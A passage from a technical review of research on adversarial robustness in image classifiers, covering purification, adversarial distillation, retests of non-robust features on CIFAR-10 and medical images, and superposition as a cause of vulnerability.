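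The choice of optimiser may matter too. Adam is a widely used variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) shows that on one arrangement of Gaussian clusters, plain gradient descent learns a linear classifier with a smaller margin than it could have, while Adam learns a nonlinear classifier closer to the best possible one. The paper also reports that Adam improves resistance to spurious features and to some changes in the data, but these results do not establish resistance to adversarial attacks.

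### What finer labels change

Li and colleagues prove that more detailed labels can prevent the averaging. They train a network to predict which of the k clusters an input comes from, then add up the cluster probabilities within each class to get a two-class answer. Each neuron aligns with a single cluster centre, and the classifier withstands perturbations of order √d, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Confusing two positive clusters now increases the loss, so gradient descent trains the network to distinguish them.

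Detailed labels alone do not guarantee a robust network. Li and colleagues construct a network that predicts every cluster correctly but is as fragile as the averaging one. Its neuron for each cluster points along that cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in the same class. The added sum does not change which cluster scores highest on clean inputs, but it gives an attacker the same dense direction as in the averaging network. Gradient descent avoids this solution when the labels are detailed, although it finds the averaging solution when they are coarse.

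To test the idea on photographs, Li and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained one ResNet-18 on the two groups and another on the original ten. The network trained on ten classes was better at separating the two groups under PGD attacks. The same was true on MNIST, where the groups were odd and even digits. However, ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers already train on ten labels and still have a robust accuracy of about zero at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. If averaging causes this vulnerability, it must also occur among patterns within a class, which the usual labels do not distinguish.

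This need not conflict with the evidence that adversarially trained networks are most robust when they share features between classes, because the two kinds of sharing are different. A shared feature such as a wheel is one pattern that appears in both cars and trucks, while an averaging neuron combines patterns that never appear together.

### Robust features in the kernel

In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) computed the neural tangent kernel for real images rather than invented data. They split its table of similarities between training images into eigenvectors, which are independent patterns of similarity, each with an eigenvalue that measures its strength. The prediction is then a sum of functions, one for each eigenvector, which they called features. They measured each feature's accuracy on new images, with and without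 an attack.

On MNIST and on CIFAR-10 pictures of cars and planes, the robust features mostly had the largest eigenvalues. On CIFAR-10, one robust feature seemed to capture an image's dominant colour and another its horizontal edges. Many features with smaller eigenvalues predicted the label but failed under attack and looked random to people. This supports Ilyas and colleagues' claim that useful non-robust features exist, and gives direct examples of them.

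In the kernel description of a wide network, gradient descent fits the features with the largest eigenvalues first. In measurements on real images, these are the robust features, so the network learns them before the fragile ones. Li and Li's model has the opposite order. Their network learns the weak pattern faster from the start because they assume that the weak patches together outweigh the strong ones. But the kernel describes networks whose hidden features barely change, so its order may not hold for ordinary networks.

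Tsilivis and Kempe also tried keeping only the robust features of the kernel. This did not produce a classifier that was both reasonably accurate and robust, so adversarial training must do more than select from the features learned in clean training.

They recomputed the kernel during both clean and adversarial training of an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In adversarial training, the kernel at first changed faster than in clean training, then settled much earlier. Its 20 largest eigenvalues also made up a larger share of the total, so the network relied more on the features that are usually robust. The early change suggests that the network learns new robust features as well as giving existing ones more weight. This does not contradict the purification theorem, because the runs started from random weights, but it is evidence against applying the principle to adversarial training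 from scratch.

### Purification in pre-training

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* also extends the purification account within the sparse coding model. It compares the best possible solutions instead of following gradient descent. Many two-layer networks come close to the lowest clean loss, including some whose neurons each mix several dictionary vectors. A network that comes equally close to the lowest adversarial loss can have only a vanishing share of such mixed neurons. This result doesn't depend on a particular optimiser, but it doesn't show that training reaches the solution.

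The same work covers contrastive learning, a form of pre-training without class labels. The network takes two inputs and predicts whether they are views of the same object. Its score is roughly the dot product of the dictionary coefficients it finds in each. Here, adversarial training purifies the neurons almost entirely through pairs of different objects. Suppose an attacker uses a mixed neuron to make an absent pattern seem present in one input. The score does not change if the other input shows the same object, because its coefficient for that pattern is zero. But a different object may contain the pattern, in which case the false match raises the score.

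Once pre-training has fully purified the neurons, clean training on a new task is enough to produce a robust classifier. This could save a lot of computation, since adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 takes about 20 hours on one GPU, compared with one hour for clean training. The approach probably works only if most of the network stays unchanged during training on the new task. When Allen-Zhu and Li froze the lower layers of a robust network and retrained the upper ones on clean images, robust accuracy fell to zero.

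### Why a robust teacher can produce a fragile student

Adversarial training can also teach a network noise instead of purifying its features or replacing fragile ones with robust ones. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, study a method in which a small "student" network trains on adversarial examples to match the graded outputs of a robust "teacher". The student often turns out worse when the teacher is more robust.

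In their model, images also consist of patches, but both patterns are robust. The student can represent only the first pattern, and a small minority of images contain the second. The remaining patches contain random noise. The student first learns the pattern it can represent, and the loss on images with that pattern falls to nearly zero. If the teacher is confident about the other images, they keep producing large gradients, and the student can reduce the loss only by memorising their noise. An attacker can then exploit the memorised noise, so the student's robust error on new images is at least about one half, even though these images contain the pattern it has learned. If the teacher is uncertain about the images with the second pattern, the student does not need to memorise noise, and its robust error tends to zero. Ordinary adversarial training behaves like distillation from the confident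 teacher, because a class label assigns all the probability to one class.

Lee and Chung looked for such images in CIFAR-10 by training 60 networks of each architecture with six methods and finding the training images that all 60 misclassified at their most robust point. For a ResNet-18, 5,217 of the 50,000 training images met this criterion, compared with 1,559 for a much larger network. They then compared two teachers across five distillation methods, one confident on the difficult images and the other uncertain. The confident teacher's students averaged 40.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and their accuracy under PGD fell by 7.2 points from its peak. The uncertain teacher's students averaged 50.6%, with a drop of 0.5 points.

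The theorem makes memorising noise easier than it is in practice by assuming that, during training, the attacker can change only the patch that contains the pattern. Training therefore doesn't penalise a student for relying on the noise patches, although the final test allows perturbations everywhere. The experiments used ordinary attacks and still showed the effect, but the two teachers differed in more than their confidence.

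The result offers another explanation of robust overfitting, which Wei and colleagues attributed to the loss of features shared between classes. They reduced robust overfitting by training with another network's graded outputs. Lee and Chung's theory predicts the same benefit if those outputs are uncertain on the difficult images. Removing these images from the training set while keeping the ordinary labels would help separate the two explanations. When Lee and Chung trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with different shares of difficult images, robust overfitting worsened as the share increased. This supports their explanation but does not rule out that losing shared features also contributes.

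## Retests of whether non-robust features are useful, 2021 to 2026

Li and Li's patch model assumes that images contain fragile patterns that predict the label. The main evidence that real photographs contain them is still the 2019 work of Ilyas and colleagues, who trained networks on relabelled and "robustified" images. Since 2021, other groups have repeated these experiments with new test sets, training methods, attacks and kinds of image. They mostly reproduced the basic effects, but several disagreed with the 2019 interpretation.

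### Fragile parts of visible patterns

Ilyas and colleagues treated robust and non-robust features separately. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) asked whether the two might depend on the same patterns. They distinguish three types of feature:

- Robust features (type A) respond to patterns that people recognise, such as the shape of a dog.
- Entangled features (type B) are fragile and respond to small parts of those patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Such a part can look meaningless on its own.
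- Artefact features (type C) are fragile and respond to quirks of the dataset that are unrelated to the visible object.

If a network learns entangled features, it should do better than chance on images in which only robust features predict the label, even if it uses only fragile ones. To get a network that uses only fragile features, Springer and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on relabelled CIFAR-10 images. They then tested it on images robustified by matching the activations of adversarially trained networks. The table gives its accuracy for several l2 radii used in training those networks.

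| Training images | Ordinary test images | Robustified, radius 1/16 | Robustified, radius 1/4 | Robustified, radius 1/2 | Robustified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.1% | 79.9% | 75.1% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| Relabelled, random labels | 46.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| Relabelled, fixed wrong labels | 21.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |

The leakage that Goh described could explain some of the random-label result but not the fixed-label result, which is only one to four points above the 10% expected from guessing. The evidence is stronger on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where the fixed-label network reached 22% to 24% accuracy, compared with 11% from guessing.

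Springer and colleagues also found that networks share robust features more than fragile ones. A clean-trained network classified 58.3% of test images correctly when the images were made to match the activations of another clean-trained network, but 79.9% when they were made to match those of a slightly robust one. Adversarial examples aimed at a particular wrong label transferred far better when they were made by attacking a slightly robust network, with a training radius of about 1/16. Li and Li later found that perturbations from a robust network transferred poorly. The strength of adversarial training may explain the difference, since transfer in the 2021 experiments fell again at larger radii.

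Entanglement is compatible with the 2019 claim that fragile features predict the label. But it makes these features less mysterious, because a perturbation that looks like noise may be changing the fine detail of something people can see.

### Reusing the features in other training methods

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept that a network trained on labeled data can learn from non-robust features. But they doubt that these features are useful in general, and compare them to a backdoor pattern planted in the training images. They think a real feature should help under any training method.

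They tested contrastive learning, masked-image modelling and diffusion, none of which uses labels. Masked-image modelling hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in. Diffusion adds noise to an image and trains the network to remove it.

Li and colleagues made robust and non-robust versions of each dataset by matching the activations of supervised networks, as in 2019. They trained a network on each version with each method, froze its hidden layers, and trained a linear classifier on their output. The relative usefulness of a version is

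(test accuracy after training on that version) / (test accuracy after training on the original images),

with the same method in both cases. The table gives the lowest value over the four methods, including supervised learning.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.791 | 0.672 |
| Non-robust | 0.307 | 0.134 |

With supervised learning alone, the non-robust version of Tiny-ImageNet scored 0.645, so the low values come from the other methods. Those values are probably still above chance. For example, if a method reaches 80% accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images, a relative usefulness of 0.307 means about 25% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

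The robust version is also easier to learn from without labels. Li and colleagues put no limit on how far an image could change when they made that version, so its images visibly resemble the class on their label. In the non-robust version, they limited the change to an l2 length of 0.5, which leaves a faint perturbation on a photograph unrelated to its label. Representing that perturbation does little to help a network fill in hidden patches, and the linear classifier can only use what the network represents. The low scores therefore show that these methods mostly fail to pick up the non-robust features, not that the features are uninformative.

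The comparison with backdoors is also imperfect, because a backdoor pattern is normally absent from ordinary photographs. A network trained on non-robust images classifies unmodified photographs well, so the non-robust features must occur in those photographs too. Requiring a feature to work with every training method would also exclude some features that people use. For example, colour helps people tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one, but contrastive learning often recolours the views of an image at random, which discourages the network from using colour.

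Another experiment by Li and colleagues gives the 2019 account some support. Starting from random noise, they extracted fragile features from a contrastive network instead of a supervised one. They then trained new networks on the results. A contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a supervised network 18.7%, and a masked-image network 10.1%. Contrastive learning therefore has its own useful fragile features, even though it doesn't use labels. Photographs may contain many such patterns, and each method may learn different ones.

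Adversarial examples also transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. An attack on the contrastive loss lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while a direct attack on the classifier lowered it to 0.8%. A simpler attack, which only pushed the image's representation away from its original value, lowered accuracy to 33.2%, so the form of the attack accounts for part of the gap. The 2019 explanation of transfer still works for supervised networks, but it needs the added condition that both networks learn in a similar way.

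### Robustified images under AutoAttack

The network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on robustified images had 21.85% robust accuracy under PGD at l2 radius 0.5. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, linked such results to obfuscated gradients, which prevent an attack from finding adversarial examples that exist nearby. They found that the training data alone can produce such gradients.

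Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was 18.9% at l2 radius 0.5, so most of the original effect survived. At l-infinity radius 4/255, it was 12.4%, compared with 14.4% under PGD. The l-infinity attack is more severe because changing all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 produces a perturbation of l2 length 0.87.

Much of the remaining robustness depended on data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. Random flips and crops raised robust accuracy from 8.2% to 19.5% at l2 radius 0.5, but clean accuracy only from 77.8% to 81.8%. According to Li and colleagues, the 2022 work used no augmentation. With the other training methods, robustified images gave almost no robustness, with robust accuracy as low as 0.23%.

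They conclude that vulnerability does not come from the data alone. Engstrom and colleagues had already conceded this in 2019, so the result mainly counts against a stronger interpretation of the original experiment, which is that training on images with only robust features is enough to make a network robust.

### Proofs that networks can learn from perturbations

The doubts about whether fragile features are real made it more important to explain why the relabelled-image experiment works at all. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the first proof. They consider two classes and a two-layer network that trains for an unlimited time on N images, all nearly at right angles to each other. Earlier work shows that such a network classifies a new input z by the sign of a linear function,

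f(z) = λ₁y₁⟨x₁, z⟩ + … + λ_N·y_N⟨x_N, z⟩,

where the xₙ are the training images, the yₙ are their labels (+1 or −1), and the λₙ are positive weights. To push an image towards a target label t, the attacker moves along the gradient of f, which is the vector

s = λ₁y₁x₁ + … + λ_N·y_N·x_N.

The perturbation is therefore ε·t·s/‖s‖. It is a faint weighted sum of all the training images, with signs given by their labels, although it looks like noise.

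A second network then trains on the perturbed images with target labels t₁ to t_N. Its decision depends on the sign of

(weighted average of tₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩) + ε·f(z)/‖s‖.

The first term comes from the visible images with their new labels, and the second from the perturbations. The second term always has the sign the original network would give. If the target labels are random, the contributions to the first term mostly cancel. For a new image that correlates weakly with all the training images, the first term is of order d/N and the second of order d/√N. With 10,000 training images, the second term would be about a hundred times as large as the first, ignoring constants. If the new image nearly copies one training image, both terms are of order d/N, and the random label can determine the prediction.

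CIFAR-10 does not meet the right-angle condition, because it has 50,000 training images in only 3,072 dimensions. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) drops this condition and allows any data distribution, but assumes a very wide network in the lazy regime. A single gradient step again gives a perturbation that is roughly a weighted sum of the training images, with more weight on those similar to the image being perturbed. The second network agrees with the first on inputs far enough from the decision boundaries, if simplified versions of the two networks agree there. The required width grows at least as fast as d², although about 100 neurons were enough in an experiment with 100-dimensional data.

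Kumano and colleagues also ran the relabelled-image experiment on real datasets and added the perturbations to random noise instead of photographs. These are their results for l2 perturbations.

| Dataset | Photographs, random labels | Photographs, fixed wrong labels | Noise, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |

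The noise version is the cleanest test, since noise has no visible content that could help. It partly worked on the two simpler datasets and failed on CIFAR-10, possibly because noise is too different from photographs.

Against the sceptics, the proofs show that perturbations can carry what a network has learned from its whole training set, and that a second network can recover it. They do not show that what the first network learned holds for new images. In one test by Kumano and colleagues, the original inputs were random noise with random labels, and a second network still recovered 99% of those labels from perturbations. This supports Wallace's view that the second network partly reconstructs the first. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can separate one-step perturbations by label even when the attacked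 network has random weights. The evidence that non-robust features are useful is therefore the second network's accuracy on real test images, which depends on the first network having learned something general.

The proofs also do not establish whether the features in the perturbations are robust or fragile. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data model, the average of label times input has the same direction as the weighted sum of all dictionary vectors, which is also the direction of the dense mixture. A perturbation built from many training images would therefore have much the same direction. The relabelled-image experiment should work on that data too, even though no dictionary vector is fragile. The experiment's success therefore does not favour Ilyas and colleagues' account over purification.

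### Sorting adversarial examples by transfer

Nakkiran had shown in 2019 that some adversarial examples contain no useful features, but not how often ordinary attacks produce them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call such examples "adversarial bugs" and measure how common they are. For each attacked network, they train four more with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights, and average the four networks' output probabilities. The score of an adversarial example is

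JS(average output on x, average output on x + δ) / (typical JS for the two classes),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The denominator is the average distance between clean images of the original class and the target class. A score near 1 means that the other networks respond as if the image had really changed class. A score near 0 means that they hardly respond, so the example exploits a weakness peculiar to the attacked network.

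The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under PGD, with a score below 0.1 counting as a bug.

| Training | l-infinity radius | Robust accuracy | Bugs among successful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Clean | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Clean | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Clean | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 5/255 | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
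| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

At 8/255, a common radius for CIFAR-10, nearly every successful attack on the clean-trained network changes something that the other networks also use. This supports the 2019 claim. At 1/255, most successful attacks are bugs, but the share falls to 23.1% if only those scoring below 0.01 count as bugs. Crawford and colleagues accept that there is probably no sharp line between the two groups.

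The shares also cover only what PGD finds near an image, not everything that exists there. Any bug within 1/255 of an image is also within 8/255, but at the larger radius PGD changes shared features instead. A defence that removed only the fragile shared features would leave the bugs.

Adversarial training seems to protect against both bugs and changes to the shared features. At 3/255, bugs fool the clean-trained network on about 38% of all test images, whereas the adversarially trained network misclassifies fewer than 17% for any reason. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, protects mainly against bugs. It lowered the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average l2 perturbation needed to change the shared features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. It therefore reduced bugs without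 strengthening the shared features, which is good evidence that these are separate weaknesses.

However, a high score shows only that separately trained networks share a weakness, and does not prove that the photographs contain a fragile pattern. Training can produce the same weakness every time from robust patterns, as in Frei and colleagues' clustered data, where one perturbation fools every network that training might produce. The measure would count that perturbation as using a feature of the data.

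Crawford and colleagues then clean-trained a network on the robustified images. It reached 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training on the original images gave 61.6%. Bugs made up only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255, so they do not explain the gap. The team then used the new network to make a second generation of robustified images. These mostly looked like their starting images, as happens with a clean-trained network. The new network had evidently learned fragile features from images that were supposed to make only robust features useful.

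Entanglement could explain this. If a robust feature consists of many small predictive parts, a network trained on clean images can learn the parts without learning the whole. But this also weakens the 2021 test for entanglement, which assumed that robustified images contain no separate fragile patterns. The 2019 finding of some robustness at small radii still holds, but not the idea that a dataset can be limited to robust features.

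### Biomedical images

Most of these tests used the same few datasets of everyday photographs and digits. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five MedMNIST datasets of small medical images: tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices and breast ultrasound. The l-infinity perturbation radius was 4/255.

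Networks trained only on the relabelled images scored well above chance on all five ordinary test sets. Balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, was 59.2% on tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 81.6% on chest X-rays (chance is 50%). Goh's concern about leakage still applies to the datasets with several classes. A version of the experiment with fixed wrong labels would give a more reliable estimate.

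Mouton and colleagues also compared clean and adversarial training on the original images. They tested the resulting models on ordinary images and on MedMNIST-C, which adds blur, noise, contrast changes and other corruptions. The two datasets below showed large effects.

| Dataset | Clean training, ordinary images | Adversarial training, ordinary images | Clean training, corrupted images | Adversarial training, corrupted images |
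|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Across the five datasets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 points. It improved accuracy on corrupted images for every dataset except chest X-rays. The networks trained only on relabelled images also lost most of their accuracy above chance when the images were corrupted, again except on chest X-rays. This suggests that non-robust features partly explain why networks trained on clean images lose accuracy on corrupted ones, though adversarial training may also help in other ways.

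The 2019 claim that fragile features are useful therefore extends to medical images, as long as the test images resemble the training images. Mouton and colleagues did not train any network on corrupted images, though doing so might narrow the gap. They recommend avoiding fragile features where safety matters and the images are likely to change, and keeping them where the only goal is accuracy on images like those in the training set.

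## Superposition as an explanation, 2022 to 2026

The relabelled-image experiments leave open whether fragile patterns exist in photographs or arise in training. Since 2022, several researchers have proposed another cause of fragility, the way networks store features. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activations. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and a change to one feature disturbs others. In the toy models below, each feature is either one coordinate of the input or a class.

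### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two dimensions has to store three features. It can represent each feature as an arrow of length one, with 120 degrees between any two arrows, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stored point with that feature's arrow. Raising the first feature by 0.1 raises its reading by 0.1 and lowers the other two readings by 0.05 each, a side effect called interference.

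A ReLU hides the interference as long as only one feature is present:

| Input | Readings | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

In the second row, both features come out at half their true value. If the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually zero, such inputs are rare, so storing three features imperfectly can be better than storing two perfectly.

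Suppose only the first feature is present, and an attacker may change the input by an l2 length of 0.1. If every feature had its own dimension, the first reading could fall by at most 0.1. Because the features here share dimensions, the attacker can reduce that reading by 0.122 by lowering the first feature by 0.082 and raising the other two by 0.041 each. When n arrows are spread evenly over m dimensions, interference multiplies the attacker's effect by √(n/m). For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the factor is about 2.2.

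### The toy autoencoder

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. Their network compresses an input x into a shorter vector h and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx  and  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the vector for one feature. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by feature importance.

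With five features and two dimensions, sparsity determines how many features the network stores and how it arranges them. When the features are dense, the network stores only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stores four, in two "antipodal" pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU gains nothing from superposition.

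The squared length of a feature's vector is close to one if the network has learned the feature and close to zero otherwise. The sum of these squared lengths divided by the number of dimensions gives the number of learned features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues attacked their networks with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of learned features per dimension.

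They did not want to guess how much of this applies to real networks, but noted that superposition could explain several known facts. Robust networks would be less accurate because they have to give up features, and adversarial examples would transfer if networks trained on similar data arrange their features in similar ways. They also briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition but eliminated it only with perturbations 80% as long as the input.

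### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea in both directions. They used the same kind of autoencoder, with 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions.

First, they trained 30 networks on data of different sparsity, with each feature present in 10% to 100% of inputs. Networks trained on sparser data had more superposition and were more vulnerable. Under the kind of attack that Elhage and colleagues used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Under a gradient attack, vulnerability also rose with superposition, but it dipped where the networks switched to antipodal pairs.

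Sparsity is an indirect way to control superposition, because it also changes the inputs used to measure vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make their estimate too low, since sparse inputs activate fewer ReLUs and so give an attacker fewer ways to change the output.

Then they trained networks on an even mix of clean and adversarial examples. At the same sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than networks trained only on clean examples. In one pair of networks they examined closely, the average interference between two features was about half as large after adversarial training. The arrangement of the remaining features looked much the same.

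The second experiment shows that adversarial training reduces superposition in this model. It does not show that the reduction makes the network robust, because adversarially trained networks were often more robust than clean-trained ones with the same number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others, which would also help explain the dip.

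### Evidence from ImageNet networks

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates a layer's activations using a few of them at a time. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18s from Salman and colleagues' collection, one trained on clean images and the others adversarially trained at l2 radii of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active directions, the reconstruction error was lower for more robust networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they cannot think of another explanation.

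A network's activations are easier for a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct when they store less about each image, whether or not the features overlap. For example, if a layer with 512 dimensions went from 500 features at right angles to 300, it would have no superposition before or after, but the autoencoder would probably do better with 300. Adversarially trained networks do discard information, such as fine detail, so this is a fairly simple explanation that could account for at least part of the result.

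Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary directions were active on adversarial examples. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 on unchanged images to 351 under PGD. This fits the idea that attacks work through many interfering features, but a perturbation made of a dense mixture could also raise the count. A one-step attack raised it only to 128, even though such attacks usually fool clean-trained networks too. The comparison needs a control with random noise, because a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary images may use more directions for any unusual input.

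No method can change superposition in a real network without also changing other things, so the evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes from toy models.

### The features that adversarial training drops

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) combined this work with that of Ilyas and colleagues. The paper proposes that adversarial training drops non-robust features, so the network has fewer features to store and needs less superposition.

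The experiment uses the same autoencoder with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Elimadi multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsities tested (0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90). The clean-trained network dropped none at 0.88 and 0.90.

Much of this result comes from the chosen scales. The strong features are 30 times as large as the weak ones, so they count 900 times as much in squared error. Ignoring all 70 weak features adds less than a tenth as much error as ignoring a single strong one.

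The attacker's radius is a tenth of the average input length, which depends almost entirely on the strong features. The radius is about 0.9 at a sparsity of 0.90 and 1.35 at 0.78, while a weak feature is never larger than 0.2. In a typical input, the attacker can erase every weak feature present without using the full radius, but cannot erase even one strong feature. At a sparsity of 0.90, ignoring the weak features adds about 0.23 to the squared error, compared with a squared radius of about 0.87. Ignoring them is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the attacker's effect even moderately.

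The weak features are thus both easy to erase and almost useless for reducing the loss, so the experiment cannot show which property leads the network to drop them. Giving these features more weight in the loss would separate the two explanations. Elimadi acknowledges that the results can be sensitive to the ratio of the scales.

Elimadi also tested a selective range of sparsities, leaving out values of 0.7 and below, where both networks drop most features, and 0.98 and above, where both keep them all. The four remaining values come from the range where adversarial training consistently drops more features than clean training, so a result for "every sparsity tested" covers only that range.

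An earlier experiment in the same work casts some doubt on the explanation. All 100 features had the same scale, so none was less robust than another, but adversarial training still dropped more of them than clean training did. Crowding must therefore be enough to cause some dropping. Elimadi found that the dropped features interfered more with the others, but measured this after training, when their arrows had shrunk to less than a hundredth of the usual length, so their directions may mean very little. A feature also counts as kept if its arrow is only slightly longer than this cutoff, so the clean-trained network may have barely stored some of the features it "kept".

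Finally, the task is to rebuild the input, without labels. Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features predict a label, but in an autoencoder each feature predicts only itself. In classification, weak features can be very useful together, and in the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues their combination is the best predictor of the label. Elimadi calls the match with the 2019 definitions an approximation.

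The result still suggests that lower superposition may be a side effect of dropping features that are easy to attack. This resembles Li and Li's patch model, where adversarial training also makes the network drop weak patterns and keep strong ones.

### Classification with too few dimensions

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a toy classification task. Each input contains varying amounts of evidence for k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input to m dimensions and computes a score for each class. Because the labeling rule is known, they could check that a perturbation had changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

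To move an input from class s to class t, the attacker should raise the difference between the two scores. If W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_s and w_t are the vectors that read out the two classes, the best l2 perturbation is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The attack therefore also changes the evidence for any other class whose stored direction lines up with w_t − w_s. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula. Robust accuracy fell as Stevinson and colleagues put more classes into the same number of dimensions:

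| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

In a separate test with as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example that left the correct label unchanged. The figures for one class per dimension are below 100%, probably because they include ordinary mistakes and perturbations that change the correct label. The link between superposition and vulnerability therefore extends beyond reconstruction, though the number of dimensions matters as well as the ratio of classes to dimensions.

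### Superposition and dense mixtures

Interference and dense mixtures both let an attacker add up many tiny effects from features unrelated to the input, but those effects come from different sources.

Superposition arises when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A hundred feature directions cannot all be at right angles in 20 dimensions, so a network that stores all hundred has to accept interference. Allen-Zhu and Li's model has enough dimensions, because its dictionary vectors are at right angles and no more numerous than the input's dimensions, and its hidden layer has more neurons than there are dictionary vectors. Allen-Zhu and Li chose this setting to show that the mixture is "an intrinsic property of gradient descent" and does not come from overlap between features. Elhage and colleagues define a representation as being in superposition if WᵀW is not invertible.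 In the worked example of a dense mixture, WᵀW is invertible, so by this definition the network has interference without superposition.

To remove the interference, a network in superposition has to give up features, whereas a network with dense mixtures can remove the mixtures and stay almost perfectly accurate. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually lowers clean accuracy, which fits superposition better. But in Allen-Zhu and Li's low-rank experiment, a rank-1 update to each layer was enough for most of the robustness. This fits dense mixtures better, because dropping 70 features from a layer of 20 dimensions would generally change the layer in many directions at once.

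Superposition and dense mixtures also give different explanations of why attacks transfer between networks. When the classes in Stevinson and colleagues' task were independent, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When some classes tended to appear together, the networks converged on nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Allen-Zhu and Li's patterns are also independent, but one perturbation direction, set by the labelling rule, fools every clean-trained network. Superposition therefore explains transfer only when features are correlated, as they certainly are in photographs, while dense mixtures explain it even when features are independent.

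The two accounts also make different predictions about what happens when a clean-trained network or its data change:

| Change | Superposition | Dense mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Wider layer, same features | More robust | Little change |
| Sparser features, same layer | Less robust | More robust |

A wider layer has room to separate its features, but the extra neurons also learn mixtures of features. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that clean training leaves the network vulnerable to adversarial perturbations at every width their theorem covers.

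The prediction about sparsity is a sharper test because the two accounts predict effects in opposite directions. In the toy autoencoder, the network tends to store more features when they are sparser. In the sparse coding model, the mixture shrinks as fewer patterns are active. With a million dictionary vectors, a dense perturbation needs a length of about 0.015 to cancel a typical score when 256 vectors are active in each input, and about 0.06 when 128 are active.

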